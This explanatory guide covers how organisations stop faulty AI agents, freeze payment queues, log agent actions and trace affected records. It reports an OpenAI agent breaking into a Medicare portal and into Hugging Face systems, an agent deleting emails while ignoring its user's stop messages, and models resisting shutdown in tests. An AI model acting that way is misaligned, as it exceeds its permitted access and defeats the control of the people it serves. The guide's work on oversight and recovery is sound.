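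A clerk can't work all this out at half past five on a Friday, so the controller should make the estimates beforehand and turn them into plain instructions, such as "three wrong in 20, stop". The tool's owner shouldn't make them alone, because a low guess for *L* keeps the agent running. Injury to a person doesn't belong in this calculation, because no one can give it a dollar value that the others would accept. Birch should put it on the list of events that always call for a stop, unless stopping would itself endanger people.

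### Levels, time limits and silence

With severity levels, people don't have to argue about how urgent a case is. The levels should reflect what could go wrong while people wait for an answer. Birch might use three levels.

| Level | What puts a case here | Who acts, and by when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An action outside the permitted scope, harm to a person, a payment wrong by more than $10,000, or three wrong amounts in 20 foreign payments | A clerk or the engineer stops the agent, then tells the accounts manager within 15 minutes | The agent stays off |
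| 2 | A smaller wrong payment, or a provider's warning about the version in use | The accounts manager decides within 30 minutes, or else a deputy within 15 more | The clerk or engineer stops all payments |
| 3 | A complaint or mismatch that nobody has looked into yet | A named clerk checks it by the end of the working day | The case moves to level 2 |

The $90,000 payment is a level 1 case, and the $3,000 shortfall on the British invoice is level 2. The levels set the minimum response, so a clerk worried by a level 2 case may stop the agent at once.

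When Birch sets the time limits, it also decides how much damage it will accept. At level 2, the agent may run for another 45 minutes before the clerk stops it. At 20 payments an hour, that is 15 more payments. If that is too many, Birch can shorten the limits or halt only the foreign payments while it waits.

The last column matters most when people may not be around to answer, such as on a Friday evening. If the procedure doesn't cover what happens when nobody replies, the agent keeps running even though nobody has decided that it should. An agent that spends money should therefore stop if nobody replies. Alder's default can be less strict, since it can tell its clerks to work out foreign amounts by hand while the tool stays on. But if it has turned on the setting that posts unaltered suggestions at five o'clock, someone has to answer before then. Where an abrupt stop is dangerous, the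 default should be to keep running in the safest reduced mode.

An answer also has to contain a decision. "Thanks, looking into it" would meet the response deadline in many offices, but the agent would go on paying. The manager should have to say that the agent must stop, that it may continue, or that the case is going to someone else, and give a reason. Only the person who receives a case should be able to lower its level, and they should do so in writing. The clerk passes on the invoice, the amount paid, the time and the version of the tool, and should not have to explain the fault first.

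AWS recommends a primary and a backup contact for every procedure, and automated alerts that specify the condition that triggered them. For example, "Three of the last 20 foreign payments don't match their invoices" is more useful than "anomaly detected". AWS also warns against storing the procedure in a system that depends on the failing agent, which it considers the most common and most dangerous mistake. Birch should keep a printed copy of the telephone numbers.

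### Telling people outside the company

Birch can't deal with some cases alone. It should call the bank first, then the provider and the supplier, because the bank may be able to hold a payment that hasn't gone through. If the agent has emailed personal data to the wrong person, EU data-protection law generally requires Birch to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

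Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets separate deadlines for reporting *serious incidents*. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident once it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't have all the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

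These deadlines probably bind nobody until December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the amended *Article 113* also states. Article 73, which sets the deadlines, is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies already. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed sections.

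Some systems may be exempt from them for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Article 26(5), which is also in a postponed section, will require deployers to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, and then the authorities. Even without a legal duty, Birch could copy two features of Article 73 into its contract with the software company. The reporting deadline would run from when someone becomes aware of the incident, and the first report could be incomplete.

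### OpenAI and Services Australia

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. The breach occurred on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed.

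OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of the company's past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. Under Article 73, that would have been two weeks late, although the Act didn't govern the case. The email went to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the break-in nine days after the email was sent.

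Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the wait to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Waiting has some merit, since a mistaken report wastes the recipient's time and may cause alarm. But Services Australia could have helped establish the facts from its own records. The weakness was also still there in September, so other intruders could have used it during those 29 days.

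OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the break-in, a longer delay than the late email, because no trigger had alerted anyone at the company. Services Australia hadn't noticed either, and Kwon agreed that it might never have found out without the email. He told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he credited this monitoring with allowing the company to tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is the company's own account of a single case, but it fits the dates of the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI couldn't report until it knew about it.

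The choice of address caused a further delay. Services Australia staff checked the inbox once a day, and there was no quick route from it to the people who coordinate a national response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. A company in this position should also telephone someone with the power to act, and keep trying until that person confirms they have understood.

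The parliamentary committee sent the Prime Minister its early advice on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November, the government published and accepted 18 recommendations from a separate review by government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, under which the government would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has not released the review's findings, so the tabled emails remain the fullest public record of why the news travelled so slowly.

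Australia has no such reporting duty yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set neither a reporting rule nor a start date. The government plans to include mandatory reporting in a bill in 2027. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome such a law. Until then, the two companies decide for themselves whether to tell anyone. A planned regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but the government has not yet defined that in hours or days.

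## How a stop takes effect in a running system

When a clerk at Birch presses the stop button, the result depends on which part of the system the button controls. An agent is several pieces of software working together. The model reads the invoice and produces only text, such as a request to pay a supplier $90,000. An ordinary program adds the request to a payment queue. A scheduler, another ordinary program, sends queued payments to the bank at 20 an hour.

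Perez stresses that a model's output becomes an action only when a program carries it out. Anyone who has to stop an agent can therefore close an account or cut a connection, no matter what the model produces. This also gives Birch several places to stop the agent, but a halt at one can leave the agent able to act through the others.

### From one invoice to the whole service

The table lists Birch's options from narrowest to widest. *Credentials* are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent use the ledger, the bank and the mail system. The speeds are typical of business software, and Birch should measure its own.

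| Stop | What it halts, and how fast | What keeps running | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one case | One invoice, within seconds, if the payment hasn't left | Every other invoice, including those with the same fault | One supplier may get its money late |
| Pause a queue | All waiting payments, once the scheduler finishes the current one | The model, which keeps adding payments to the queue | Correct payments go out late, and a careless release sends the wrong ones too |
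| Make the tool read-only | New ledger entries, payment requests and emails, from the next attempt | Reading, calculating, and payments already in the queue | Half-finished tasks fail at their next step |
| Withdraw one permission, such as paying | New payment requests, from the next time the software checks the permission | Ledger entries and emails | The agent may record and announce payments it can't make |
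| Revoke credentials | New logins at once, but open sessions sometimes only after minutes or hours | The model, and any software with its own credentials | Other programs that share the credentials stop too |
| Switch off the model | New readings and requests, within seconds | The program, the scheduler and the queue | Any other job that depends on the model |
| Withdraw the service | The tool's work for Birch, or for every customer, in minutes to days | Payments already with the bank, and any queue that Birch runs itself | Correct work stops too, and staff may lose access to the tool's logs |

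A wider stop doesn't necessarily include the narrower ones. Switching off the model prevents the agent from reading more invoices but leaves the queue running, while pausing the queue still lets the agent read invoices. So Birch will often need two or three of these stops together.

The names can also be misleading. An engineer who makes the agent "read-only" may have blocked changes to the ledger but forgotten to block email. Withdrawing one permission can also fail. Perez warns that the program may retry or send the task through another channel. If Birch closes the agent's direct connection to the bank but still lets it upload payment files, payments may still go out.

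If the fault affects only foreign invoices, Birch would like to hold those and let the agent continue with the rest, which is 94% of the work by Alder's figures. But version 14 reads pesos as dollars, so a filter based on the currency the agent recorded would let through the invoices it should hold. Birch has to identify foreign invoices from data the agent didn't produce, such as the supplier's country in the purchasing records.

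More precise controls need software that checks each action before it happens. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses besides allowing or refusing an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's powers, modify the action, defer it until a condition is met, or roll it back. Birch could, for example, defer every payment to a foreign supplier until a clerk has seen the invoice. In Tallam's test version, each decision took less than ten millionths of a second, so checking every action need not slow the agent down. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with a working agent.

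The widest stop is often outside the deployer's control, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

### The payments still in the queue

*Work in progress* means the tasks a tool has started or queued but not finished when it is stopped. Suppose Birch gave the agent a backlog of 720 foreign invoices before setting up any of the checks described earlier. Version 14 misread a quarter of them, or 180. By half past five on the Friday, the scheduler had sent 440 payments to the bank, 110 of them wrong. The other 280 were still in the queue, 70 of them wrong.

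The engineer switches off the model. The forty new invoices stay unread, and the screen shows the agent as stopped. But the 280 payments already contain everything the bank needs, so the scheduler keeps sending them. At 20 an hour, the last one leaves at half past seven on Saturday morning, and Birch then has 180 wrong payments to recover instead of 110. The exposure window also closes fourteen hours later than anyone thinks, so a search that ends at half past five on Friday would miss 70 of the wrong payments.

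Birch should therefore hold the payment queue first, then switch off the model. This also delays 210 correct payments, and nobody yet knows which ones they are. If a clerk needs five minutes to compare a payment with its invoice, four clerks can check all 280 in about six hours and release the correct ones. Birch should freeze the queue rather than delete it, because it contains the only list of unfinished payments and the agent has already posted a ledger entry for each one.

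A person should also check that the stop has worked. The engineer can look at the bank's list of outgoing payments and wait until no new payment has appeared for fifteen minutes. At the normal rate, about five payments would leave in that time. The agent's status screen is weaker evidence, because it may show only the model's status.

Birch could also delay payments so that more are still in the queue when somebody notices a fault. Perez proposes a compulsory delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions, so that a bank transfer waits before settlement or a deletion stays recoverable for a time. About five wrong payments leave Birch each hour, so a ten-hour delay would have kept 50 of the 110 wrong payments from leaving. The delay matters little when an invoice is due in thirty days, but could matter for an urgent payment. Perez would limit such delays to actions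 whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

### What counts as a safe state

A *safe state* is a condition in which a halted system can stay without causing further harm. Perez points out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a safe state but doesn't define the term. Engineers who build industrial machines use more exact terms from IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines. It distinguishes three kinds of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for the company's robot arms.

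- **Category 0** removes the power immediately, whatever the machine is doing.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

According to *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutting down a machine when there is danger, while category 2 is only for changing its mode of operation. A risk assessment determines which of these stop functions a machine needs, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*.

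At Birch, the equivalent of category 0 is to cut off the scheduler's access to the bank at once. For category 1, the scheduler starts no new payment, waits for the bank to confirm the one it has just sent, records how far it got and then loses its access. For category 2, it stops sending but keeps its access. Category 2 is convenient while the engineer installs an update but a poor choice during a fault, because anyone who restarts the scheduler by mistake can send the whole queue.

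For a wrong amount, Birch should normally use category 1 with a limit of perhaps a minute, after which access ends anyway. If the agent has changed a supplier's bank details without permission, category 0 is better, because nobody knows what else it has done and a lost confirmation does less harm than another minute of access.

The comparison with machines is limited because cutting a robot's power stops its motors, but the bank can complete a payment it has already accepted without anything more from Birch. Cutting the power to the agent's own computer may even make matters worse because, as Perez notes, it can corrupt the logs that people need to reconstruct what happened while leaving the outside effects unchanged.

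A stop can also remove something that was keeping the system safe. In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire during the night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

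Birch could have a similar hidden dependency. Suppose the agent also looks for duplicate invoices and cancels their payments before the scheduler sends them. If the agent is off while the scheduler is running, the duplicate payments go out too. Before writing the procedure, the engineer should list everything that relies on the agent and decide what will replace it during a stop.

### Finishing or reversing half-done tasks

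Some tasks are safer to finish than to abandon. When the American regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Similarly, stopping a tool while it processes an invoice can leave a ledger entry without a payment, or a payment without the email that should follow it.

If the agent has posted the entry but the payment is still in the queue, the ledger shows a payment that hasn't gone out. A clerk can complete the task if the amount is right. If it's wrong, they should remove the payment from the queue and reverse the entry. If the money has gone but the email hasn't, a clerk can send the email if the amount was right. If it was wrong, they should hold the email back, since the supplier would take it to mean that Birch meant to pay that amount.

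The hardest case is a payment that the scheduler sent just before losing its connection. The bank may have made the payment without Birch receiving the confirmation. If a clerk sends it again, Birch may pay twice, and if the clerk reverses the ledger entry, that may erase the record of a real payment, so the clerk must ask the bank first. Even a category 0 stop therefore needs a list of tasks whose outcome is unknown, and a named person to work through it.

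### Why the stop should work outside the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting emails anyway. She sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation.

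Yue says her inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version, and lost her instruction in the process. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her message to the agent afterwards, in which she wrote that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, in a summary marked as AI-generated.

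This is one user's account, without a technical investigation, but it shows the difference between asking an agent to stop and forcing it to stop. Her messages had an effect only if the agent acted on them. Ending the processes was a control outside the agent and worked regardless of its response, but she had to go to another room to use it.

Stronger wording isn't a reliable remedy, since some models in laboratory tests have resisted shutdown even when instructed to allow it. Perez therefore wants stops to depend on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or get around. At Birch, the button should act on the queue, the credentials and the program through an account the agent can't access. It should also work from a phone. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez also wants a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a login. His example is a connected oven that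 overheats while only a child is at home.

A control outside the agent can still fail. In many chemical plants, a loss of power or signal automatically moves the process towards a safe state. Tallam applies the same principle to agents by blocking an action unless every relevant control has explicitly approved it. Birch could let the scheduler's permission to pay expire at six every evening unless a clerk renews it. On the Friday in the example, 10 more payments would go out after half past five instead of 280. But a clerk who forgets to renew the permission will delay a night's correct payments.

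The stop control is also software that somebody could tamper with. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Birch should let very few people change the control and should test it regularly.

Sometimes the organisation affected by an agent's actions stops them, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. IT Brief Australia reports that Hugging Face closed the paths the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials.

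Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name the system's owner. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

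Hugging Face could act without knowing the source because it controlled the systems under attack. Birch's bank has the same kind of control over outgoing payments. Birch should arrange in advance for the bank to block those payments when someone in a named role telephones, which would work even if Birch's engineer and the software company were both unreachable. The block would protect only the account it covers, so the agent could still post wrong ledger entries and send emails until Birch stopped the agent itself.

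### Old suggestions at Alder

Alder's tool doesn't pay anyone, but clerks can still use the suggestions it has already made after the model is switched off. A clerk who opened an invoice at four o'clock still has the wrong amount, $90,000, on the screen. The software may also keep a cache, a stored copy of recent suggestions that it displays without running the model again. Other wrong amounts may be in spreadsheets that people exported last week, or in a report that goes to managers automatically every Monday.

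Alder must first turn off the setting that posts unaltered suggestions at five o'clock, if it is on. It can then hide version 14's suggestions for all foreign suppliers, clear the cache and make every open screen reload. It should also cancel the Monday report. To check the result, someone can open a known faulty invoice on two computers, including one that was on before the stop.

The screen should show a notice in place of the amount, such as "Suggestion withdrawn. Work out the amount from the invoice." If the field is blank, a clerk may assume it's still loading, or copy the figure from an old export. Alder should hide the suggestions without deleting them, because the search for affected records depends on knowing what the tool suggested, when, and to whom. Alder can't hide the copies in exported files, so it has to tell the people who have them to stop using the figures.

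### Doing the work by hand

Suppliers still expect to be paid while the agent is off. A *manual fallback* is a way for people to do the essential part of a tool's work without it. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a defined minimum of service during an AI stoppage, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments, but he doesn't expect them to maintain normal service. The same standard is realistic for Birch.

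If Birch receives 200 invoices a day and a clerk needs ten minutes to enter, pay and announce each one, the work takes about 33 hours a day, which would occupy five of the twelve clerks full-time. If only 50 of the invoices are urgent, a little over one clerk is enough. But the other 150 will also fall due, so Birch can rely on the minimum for only a few days.

The clerks need their own access to the ledger and the bank, because if they share the agent's credentials, revoking those will lock them out too. They also need a list of suppliers, bank details and due dates that the agent cannot change, and an independent source of exchange rates. Before paying any invoice by hand, they must look for it in the frozen queue and on the bank's list. Otherwise a supplier may be paid twice, once by the clerk and again when Birch releases the queue.

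A fallback also requires people who know how to do the work. Clerks who joined Birch after it started using the agent may never have paid a foreign invoice by hand. Every few months, Birch could turn the agent off for an afternoon and have them process the invoices. The clerks would get practice, and the engineer could check whether turning the agent off stops its payments.

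## How affected records are found

Once the tool has stopped, someone has to find every *affected record*, meaning any record, decision or message that the faulty tool changed or influenced. A clerk happened to notice the $90,000 payment, but other affected records may have gone unnoticed.

Suppose this time that Birch is clearing a year-end backlog, with a scheduler fast enough to keep up. Version 14 goes live on Monday at 09:00, and the stop takes full effect on Wednesday at 15:00. In between, the agent handles 4,000 invoices, 240 of them in foreign currencies. The backlog contains many invoices of the kinds that version 14 misreads, so the agent gets 180 of the 240 wrong, but Birch doesn't know that yet.

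### From 4,000 invoices to 180

Birch first determines the exposure window. It knows when the window closed because the engineer watched the bank's list until no more payments appeared. The first wrong amount may have come at 09:40 on Monday, but nobody can know that until the search is over, so Birch should start the window when version 14 went live. This gives a window of 54 hours. Birch should also add an hour at each end in case the bank's clock and the ledger's clock differ.

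Next, Birch lists everything that version 14 handled in that time. The list includes tasks that failed halfway and invoices the agent read for some other purpose, such as looking for duplicates.

Birch then narrows the list of 4,000 to the inputs that could trigger the fault, in this case invoices in foreign currencies. It identifies these 240 invoices by the supplier's country in the purchasing records, as it would for a partial stop.

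In the fourth step, the engineer recomputes those 240 amounts by running version 13 on the stored invoices, in a copy of the system with no connection to the bank. Of these, 180 differ from version 14's amounts. The copy must use the exchange rates of the original day, or every foreign amount will look wrong. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the engineer should run version 13 twice and check how often the results differ. A person then reads the 180 invoices, because version 13 can make mistakes too. At five minutes each, that takes 15 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 4,000.

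Security researchers used this comparison before there were AI agents. In *Retroactive auditing*, Wang, Zeldovich and Kaashoek (2012) ran two copies of a program on the same past inputs, one with a security patch and one without, to find out whether anyone had exploited the weakness before the patch.

Finally, Birch traces each of the 180 wrong amounts to everything that used it. Each ledger entry feeds the supplier's balance, the month's spending total and the cash forecast, and the treasurer may have delayed a purchase because of that forecast. Birch should also check the agent's saved notes, since a wrong note could cause errors in invoices long after the window has closed.

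### Testing whether the rule was too narrow

A search can select records that the fault didn't affect, called *false alarms*, or leave out records that it did affect, called *missed records*. The 60 foreign invoices that version 14 read correctly are false alarms, and checking them by hand would take five hours. A missed record is usually worse, because nobody will repair it.

Any missed invoices are among the 3,760 that Birch excluded. Suppose a supplier based in Ohio bills in Canadian dollars but writes them with a plain "$". Version 14 would have misread all 40 of its invoices, but the selection rule would skip them because the supplier's country is the United States.

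Birch can test for this by drawing a random sample from the 3,760 and having a person compare each payment with its invoice. If *K* of the excluded invoices are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is C(3760 − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(3760, *n*). With 40 wrong invoices, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about a third of the time. A sample of 300 would contain at least one 96% of the time and would take 25 hours to read.

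Even with a clean sample of 300, Birch could still have missed a couple of dozen records. If 36 or more of the excluded invoices were wrong, the sample would have included at least one of them at least 95% of the time. Birch can decide whether that risk is acceptable by looking at the size of the payments. It may also want to read every excluded invoice above $50,000.

The sample will also contain mistakes that version 14 didn't cause. If the tool normally gets 2% of its amounts wrong, about six of the 300 will be ordinary errors. The engineer can identify them by running version 13 on the same invoices. If only version 14 gets an invoice wrong, the rule was too narrow, and Birch has to work out what the invoice has in common with others, widen the rule and draw a new sample. If both versions make the same mistake, it may be an ordinary error. But if several such mistakes look alike, the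 fault may be older than version 14, and Birch should also sample the week before Monday.

If rerunning costs little, Birch could run version 13 on all 4,000 invoices instead of narrowing them down first. That would find the Canadian invoices at once. Birch should still have a person read a sample, because comparing the two versions' outputs can't reveal an error that appears in both.

### When the log has gaps

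All of this assumes that Birch logged which version handled each invoice and kept the invoices. If it has no record of the version, and the software company can say only that it released version 14 sometime in the preceding week, Birch has to search 9,000 invoices, 540 of them foreign.

| What Birch logged | What it has to do | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Version and input | Rerun 240 invoices and read the 180 that differ | 15 hours |
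| Input only | Rerun 540 invoices and read the 180 that differ | 15 hours |
| Version only | Find the originals of 240 invoices and read them all | 20 hours, plus the time to find them |
| Neither | Find the originals of 540 invoices and read them all | 45 hours, plus the time to find them |

Logging the input is more useful here than logging the version, but only because version 13 still exists to compare against. The table also assumes that the purchasing records show each supplier's country. Without that information, Birch would have to read all 4,000 originals if it had logged the version, or all 9,000 (750 hours of work) if it hadn't.

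A version number may not be enough either, because the invoice tool may send its requests to a model that another company runs, and that company can change the model without changing its name. The system for testing agents in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records both the model requested and the model the supplier reported using.

### What to log when the tool acts

Birch can't add missing evidence after the event, so it has to decide in advance what to record for every action. The table lists the minimum.

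| Item | What it holds at Birch | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The tool's version, and the model requested and reported | Separating version 14's work from version 13's |
| Prompt and settings | The agent's instructions, its options and any saved notes it read | Rerunning the task under the same conditions |
| Input | The invoice, or a reference to an archived copy | Recomputing the amount |
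| Output | The amount and currency the tool produced | Knowing what the tool got wrong, if someone has since changed the ledger |
| Tool call | The exact request to the ledger, bank or mail system, with its time and the reply | Knowing which actions took effect |
| Record identifier | The number of the ledger entry, payment or email | Getting from the action to the record it changed |
| Prior state | The content of the record just before the action | Restoring it |
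| Person who accepted the output | The clerk, the time, and any change they made | Knowing whom to ask |

A log with an entry for every action can still be useless if the entries leave out key details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent queried a database but not what it asked for or what came back. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, no number of other entries can show whether the agent followed the rule. At Birch, for instance, ten thousand entries without a currency field would not show whether the agent had ever treated pesos as dollars.

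*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers for more than is in the table. It says logs should include how the agent broke down its goal, the plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. It also makes whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents responsible for keeping their logs consistent with each other. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that people can't in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning from saved copies of its state alone, so those copies don't replace these logs. For an invoice search, though, the reasoning matters least. The agent's written explanation may suggest where to look, but the invoice and the bank's record show whether the amount was right.

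Birch can record an agent's actions automatically by sending them all through one checkpoint. Nian and colleagues report on a program of this kind that checks each request before it takes effect and writes a signed record. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to the seconds a model may take to answer. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer and keeps a simpler log, with one line per action listing the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files read and changed.

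The log should also be outside the agent's control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the software running the agent kept a log of its own actions. Each entry was mathematically linked to the one before it so that later edits would show. Researchers left out or invented 28 entries, and checking the links exposed none of these changes, because the links show only edits to entries already written. A log kept outside that software exposed all 28. This evidence comes from one preprint with few cases, but Birch already has an outside log, the bank's list of payments, and should compare it with the agent's log before trusting either.

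### Why advice is harder to trace

At Alder, the same fault produces 180 wrong suggestions. The software can record who opened each one and who clicked "accept", but not what the clerk did with the figure afterwards. The clerk may have read it to a colleague by phone, or decided to delay another supplier's payment because $90,000 was about to go out. British doctors' surgeries faced this problem in 2016, after software miscalculated some patients' QRISK2 scores, which estimate heart-disease risk.

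In *Remediation*, an essay on what happens after an agent goes wrong, Vanlightly points out that a wrong finding can mislead other programs as well as people. He suggests asking beforehand whether the logs contain enough information for a person to carry out the repair.

Alder can begin by comparing the 180 wrong suggestions with the ledger. If an entry matches the wrong suggestion exactly, the clerk almost certainly relied on the tool, since few people would enter a 90,000-peso invoice as $90,000 on their own. If the entry is correct, the clerk overrode the suggestion but may already have used the wrong figure somewhere else. Other entries will match neither amount. For example, a clerk who deducted a 5% discount from the suggestion would have entered $85,500, which a search for $90,000 would miss.

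So Alder also has to ask the clerks. The 180 suggestions come to nine for each of the 20 clerks, so a message can list them: "On Tuesday you opened these nine invoices. Where did you use the amounts?" Alder should send it within a day or two, before people forget. If the tool was posting unaltered suggestions at five o'clock, the log must also separate the amounts that a clerk accepted from those that posted because nobody touched them. If both are marked "accepted", Alder would end up asking people who never saw the figure.

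### Retro and Warp

The last step of the search, following an error into later work, comes from research on repairing computers after a break-in. An intruder changes a file, an uncompromised program reads it and writes another file, and within a week the damage is mixed with users' legitimate work. Restoring last week's backup would discard all of that work.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that separates an intruder's changes from legitimate ones. While the computer runs normally, Retro logs what each program reads and writes, and builds a graph of which actions depended on which. When an administrator identifies the intruder's first action, Retro restores the files that action changed and reruns the legitimate actions that used them. If a program's input is unchanged, Retro doesn't rerun the program or trace effects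 through it any further.

That check greatly reduced the number of repairs in one test, where an attacker had changed the administrator's password and many programs later read the password file. Retro repaired one process and four files instead of 430 processes and 274 files, because most programs had read parts of the file that the attacker hadn't touched.

The same check works in an office. Suppose Birch's software blocks orders from any supplier that Birch has paid more than $100,000 this year. If the Mexican supplier's total was $97,000 and should have been $12,000, the software would have allowed its orders with either total, so nobody needs to review them. But if a manager saw the $97,000 and decided to find a cheaper supplier, someone should review that decision, because the wrong total may have influenced it.

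In tests of Retro on ten scenarios, six needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm a detail, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. An earlier system, Taser, lacked the check and wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files. When its users told it to ignore some kinds of link, it missed parts of the attacks instead. Retro was more precise, but according to Kim and colleagues it slowed programs by 35% to 127% on a single processor core and produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day.

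Retro requires someone to find the intruder's first action, but its successor, Warp, requires only the corrected program. *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes how Warp reruns past requests to a website on the corrected code. A request may have been affected only if it now behaves differently. Birch does much the same when it runs version 13 on old invoices.

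Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on a wiki with 100 users and about 1,000 page visits. It repaired all six faults they tried, five of them attacks and one an administrator's mistake. In four cases it had to rerun only 13 to 22 visits, which took between 11 and 30 seconds. In the other two, the correction affected every visit, so Warp reran them all and took nearly half an hour, about ten times as long as the original work. An invoice tool could have the same problem if the fault were in the part that reads dates, because all 4,000 invoices could have triggered it and no selection rule would narrow down which ones to check.

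Warp can help find the people affected by a leak of private information, though it can't take the information back. Birch could likewise use its log to list every supplier who received a wrong email.

Both systems recorded nearly everything that happened on the machines they protected. Birch can't see its supplier's accounts or its clerks' conversations in that detail. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, extended the method to several connected machines, but they built only an early prototype, and every machine would have to take part.

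### What an agent's log leaves out

Retro could identify which file a program had read. With an agent, knowing what it read is often not enough to tell what it relied on. Before posting an entry, Birch's agent might open the invoice, the contract and a saved note about the supplier. The log shows that it opened all three but not which one it took the amount from. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) treats this as the central problem with agent logs, which record what an agent did but not what each step relied on. He grades each link between steps as *observed* if the log shows it, *declared* if extra logging supplied it, and *inferred* if it depends on an assumption. Even an observed link proves only that two steps touched the same thing.

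Birch can use a similar scheme for its own list. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a useful middle grade for links that an intervention supports. For example, the engineer could remove the saved note and rerun the task. If the amount changes, the note probably affected it. A guessed link can stay on the list, but someone should check it before Birch asks a supplier for money.

Saved notes are worth checking because agents may rely on them in later decisions. *StateWise* (2026) examined 100 sessions with coding agents and found 40 apparent cases of an agent basing a later decision on an old record, sometimes after conflicting evidence had appeared.

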